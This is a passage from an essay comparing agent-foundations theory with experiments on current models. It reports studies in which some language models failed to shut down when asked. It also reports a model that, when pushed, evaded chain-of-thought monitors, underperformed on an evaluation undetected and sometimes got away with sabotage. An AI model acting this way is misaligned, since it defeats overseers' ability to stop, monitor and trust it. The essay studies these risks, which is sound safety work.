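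Thorstad adds that the study covered a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that one model caused most of the failures. He is right that the study is weak evidence about catastrophes, but it also doesn't show that models would comply when more was at stake. An off switch that fails in 2% of attempts would be unacceptable on most industrial machines.

More recently, *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models on realistic programming work from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, and from replayed coding sessions called SWE-chat. The models had explicit instructions to shut down on request and could check whether a request was genuine. Some models still failed to comply in each setting, occasionally even after confirming that the request was genuine.

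The rates were much lower than in the maths test. On the replayed sessions, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%, while the other four models always complied. Those four also stayed at or below 1.1% on both benchmarks. In the replayed sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7% of direct requests to stop, but with only 0.3% of requests that cancelled the task. Cancelling the task removes the reason to carry on, so we would expect this difference if unfinished work causes most of the problem. In most failures on the benchmarks, the model carried on working without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

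### Did the theory guide the later work?

Theory clearly guided the training method. Thornley noticed that the impossibility theorems assume completeness, asked what an agent without it would do, and designed a reward to produce that behaviour. Without those theorems, an engineer would probably not have decided to train a model to choose at random how long it runs. The work took about ten years, and most other theoretical proposals haven't got as far. Cullen and colleagues say that many are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents, and name only three, including their own, that anyone has tested experimentally.

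The tests on language models used little of the theory beyond its question and the reason for asking it. The most effective remedy was a clearer prompt, which didn't take a theorem to find. Clearer prompts work because these models already try to follow instructions. Soares and Thornley were worried about an agent that doesn't, and the tests provide little information about what would help with that.

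Researchers also narrowed the problem as they added detail. Thornley kept all of the 2015 requirements except the one about subsystems and successors, and the language-model tests mainly check whether a model stops when told to. None of these experiments measures whether a model would accept a small disadvantage to keep its off switch working, which is where utility indifference failed in 2015. Developers could test this now, because language models already write software that controls other programs. They could ask a model to build such a system in a setting where supporting a stop command is slightly inconvenient, and see whether the model supports it anyway.

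## Whether knowledge of today's systems will carry over to later ones

Clearer prompts reduced resistance to shutdown because today's language models mostly try to follow instructions. Every finding about present-day models depends on conditions like this one, and is no longer useful when they stop holding. The past nine years give a rough idea of which conditions last.

### What has changed since 2017

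Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate between languages. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. As far as their makers have disclosed, the strongest language models of 2026 still work roughly like this, and developers still begin by training them to predict text.

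Many leading models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Some models are hybrids, which use ordinary attention in only some layers because it keeps a record of every earlier token, and that takes a lot of memory in a long document. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (October 2025) uses it in a quarter of its layers. The other layers update a fixed-size summary, much as older recurrent networks did.

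A change in training has probably mattered more than either of these. DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning, mainly by rewarding correct answers. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. A model trained this way no longer just imitates people, so any argument that language models are safe because they imitate people became weaker, even though the architecture hadn't changed.

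OpenAI has since changed the architecture too. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that part of GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a token through the same block of layers several times. A ten-layer block that runs eight times does 80 layers' worth of computation with ten layers' worth of weights. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But each pass produces only lists of numbers, which people can't read.

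All of these systems are still neural networks that developers train by gradient descent, so the assumption at the third level has held through the design changes since 2017. The results at that level may not carry over as well. ARC had no method for random recurrent networks, and a looped transformer reuses its weights in much the same way, so a theory can apply to a new design in principle without yet producing useful results about it.

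### Written reasoning becomes less dependable

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that an agent is about to do something unauthorised. This works only if the model has to write down its plans and doesn't disguise them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

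According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile". When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, and could sometimes get away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

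Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

A model's reasoning can be hard to read even without looping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first reports of looping were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. R1-Zero is evidence for his second point, because it had no loop but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For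 R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so this assumption began to weaken within two years. It still partly holds, and companies could preserve more of it if they accepted some drawbacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead the setting of an industry standard, because other companies might loop more of their models even if OpenAI doesn't.

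### Tests of transfer

Researchers can test whether a method carries over by trying it on a different architecture. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three methods developed on transformers to Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. Both carry a fixed-size summary forward instead of attending to every earlier token. The methods mostly worked. The researchers used them to change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity, to read its provisional predictions from its middle layers, and to recover correct answers from models they had trained to give wrong ones in certain situations.

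Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a small transformer with a small Mamba model in the same year. The models had learned mostly similar features and used similar mechanisms to continue a phrase that had appeared earlier in the text. But Mamba stored information about each token one position later, so anyone who looked for the mechanism where a transformer keeps it would have missed it.

Other researchers have studied whether different networks come to represent the world in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do. They found that the better a language model was, the more closely the similarities it represented between captions followed those a vision model represented between the matching pictures. But the agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that was a lot. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between different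 models' internal codes for text without using any matched examples. The similarity between their translations and the correct codes was as high as 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

Later work supports a more modest claim. In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared, but the items most alike in one network still tended to be most alike in others.

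This is roughly what we would expect from Wentworth's work on natural latents, though that work may not cover concepts like an intention to deceive. These studies also mostly compare networks of broadly similar ability, so they show the effects of changing a system's design but not of making it much more capable than the people studying it.

### Ruthenis's objection

That second change worried Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person can do intellectually.) He argued that people use the word "AI" for two different things. One is whatever current training methods produce. The other is what alignment theorists fear, a system that models the world and plans as people do, but with more processing power and different values. He thought humans were a better guide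 to AGI than language models, because humans were the only known systems that planned like this.

Ruthenis accepted the evidence that language models weren't secretly plotting anything. He took it to show that they weren't general intelligences, and thought that whatever made them safe also made them incapable of great discoveries. Since companies want models that can make such discoveries, he expected them to remove the safety too. He imagined a researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe, later improves them with a small architectural change, and doesn't notice that the reasons for the conclusion no longer hold.

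Astra's loop is a mild example of such a change. OpenAI made it for efficiency, and it affected something that monitoring relies on, though people noticed at once. The scenario also fits badly with the essay's title. If a small change can make a current model dangerous, the versions before and after it are otherwise nearly the same, so research on the first should reveal a lot about the second. Ruthenis could answer that the small change is the part that matters.

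One critic replied that an analogy is useful only if the same mechanism is at work in both cases. Future networks will probably share some training methods with present ones, but nobody has shown what mechanism they will share with people. People also mostly care about one another and haven't destroyed the world, so someone could use the same comparison to argue that AGI will be safe. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been entirely accurate. He still held that an AGI's thinking may include processes that current models lack, and that people building AGI should have to show it won't be dangerous.

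Another critic distinguished planning in writing from planning inside a single pass through the network. An agent built from language models could be very powerful and still do all its serious planning in text that people can read. The critic thought there was about a 15% chance that AI could automate research without being able to plan in secret. Today's monitoring methods would carry over well to such an AI, but Astra's results make it look less likely than it did in 2023.

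A later reviewer of Ruthenis's essay called its thesis overstated. The reviewer argued that a network might become an agent by learning to predict text full of people's decisions, and that a system that does well on so many tasks probably shares at least some important algorithms with the human brain. But the reviewer warned against concluding from current models' good behaviour that alignment is easy. No current model has been in the dangerous situation, where the goal is too complicated to specify, developers can't simulate the circumstances, and the system is capable enough to make a catastrophic mistake. Theories that predict catastrophe in that situation also predict roughly the behaviour we see now, so this behaviour is little evidence against them.

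Ruthenis predicted that scaling up the existing training setup even a thousandfold wouldn't produce agency or outstanding discoveries. Since then, agents built from language models have attacked a real company, and OpenAI has announced proofs of famous conjectures. He could reply that reinforcement learning turned these models into a different kind of system, and his prediction did assume that the training setup would stay the same. But that reply would make it unclear which systems his claim covers, and it would imply that the change happened gradually, in models researchers could study along the way.

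### Whether something will replace language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks the industry is studying the wrong kind of system. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he said in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants AI to learn a model of the world, largely from video and other sensory data, and to plan by searching for actions whose predicted results score well.

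Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that more brain-like AI will replace language models. He expects that once it starts to look promising, it will need very little further research to become superintelligent. He thinks language models behave fairly decently because they imitate people, and a system that gets its goals from reinforcement learning from the start won't have that advantage.

If either LeCun or Byrnes is right, much of the research on language models will become obsolete. LeCun's systems would still be neural networks trained by gradient descent, though, so the science of deep learning would still apply. They would also have a separate world model and a planner that searches for the best action. Early agent foundations research assumed this structure, which language models lack, so the most abstract research may become more relevant. Byrnes's forecast is worse for all researchers who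 rely on experiments, because they would have so little time to study the new systems.

OpenAI is relying on language models, and said in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Language models could do the research that leads to their own replacement, so this plan conflicts with LeCun's view less than it seems to. Knowing how language models work would then help people decide whether to trust them with that research, but might not reveal much about the systems they design.

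One reader of Ruthenis's essay suggested treating alignment research as contingency planning. Researchers would list the ways advanced AI might work, estimate how safe each would be, and record the best alignment proposals for each. That seems useful whoever turns out to be right, because it is often unclear now which findings depend on which design.

### How much time is left

The choice also depends on when advanced AI arrives. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, had much longer timelines. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together,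 these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

The two forecasts are about different things, since the institute's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than automating research projects. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Still, the difference between two years and 24 matters a great deal to someone choosing what to work on now.

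Whether research on current models or general theory is more likely to help can depend on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding about current models has a 20% chance of becoming obsolete each year, and a general theoretical result has a 2% chance. The finding about current models then has a 64% chance of still being valid after two years and a 0.5% chance after 24, compared with 96% and 62% for the general result. Suppose also that research on current models has a 10% chance of producing a usable method within two years, while general theory has a 1% chance within two years and a 20% chance within 24. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, after two years, research on current models has about a 6% chance of helping and theory has about a 1% chance. If it arrives in 2050, after 24 years, theory has about a 12% chance, and a method based on current models has almost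 none.

That exaggerates the case for theory, because experimenters don't have to stop in 2028. In 2048 they could study the models of 2048, which would again be only two years old when it mattered. But they can't start that work now, whereas theorists can start theirs. With 24 years to go, that is a good reason to do more theory first and more experiments later, but two years would be too short to put the experiments off.

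Some people think theory could succeed sooner. *Idealized agents are approximate causal mirrors*, a page on LessWrong, includes a fairly optimistic forecast that agent foundations can solve alignment in time, with a self-imposed deadline of 2030. In 2025, however, Altair did not yet have a theory strong enough to test. People might also align the first automated researchers well enough to trust them, stop anyone from building superintelligence for a while, and have those researchers work on the theory. Agent foundations could then be valuable even if AI advances quickly, provided that AI is any good at that work.

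### Whether AI makes theory cheaper

AI has become much better at mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* said that the correctness of proofs at this level is hard to establish without expert review. By summer, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its models had solved ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade.

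On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each published group of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If alignment theorists could get proofs with that little computing power, they might not need decades for their work.

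Nobody has independently verified all 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

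OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

Researchers in agent foundations have reported much less help. In a March 2026 LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell wrote that Lorell tries to give language models tasks at least once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could occasionally combine a few into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Someone later asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol were better,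 and was told it was too early to say.

These reports are compatible because they involve different models and different tasks. Lorell and his colleague were using older models, and OpenAI hasn't released the one that wrote the manuscripts. A mathematician can give a model an exact conjecture and ask for a proof, but much of agent foundations is working out what the conjecture should be. Kosoy could ask for a regret bound in a setting she has already defined, while ARC can't yet ask for a proof that every network has a "mechanistic" estimator because it doesn't know how to define "mechanistic".

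Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also came up with some of the questions it answered, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, AI may also become useful for the harder part of the theory.

Proofs that nobody understands would be of limited use for deconfusion, which aims to make people less confused. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't follow the model's paper on one of his favourite problems. Checking a proof by computer doesn't solve this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof doesn't match the one in the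 paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem. In alignment, a mismatch could be much worse, because a computer could correctly verify that a system is "safe" under a definition that leaves out something important.

AI can still help with the parts that are already precise. A model that is good at mathematics could check every paper in the field for errors like the wrong definition of stability in the original debate preprint. It would also be fairly safe to use, because people can check a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it, as long as they chose the definitions themselves.

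But experiments are also getting easier. Lorell's colleague said that AI had sped up their coding dramatically but was almost useless for new theory, and Chen and colleagues' agents ran whole alignment experiments by themselves. So far, AI has probably reduced the effort needed to study present-day models more than the effort needed for agent foundations.
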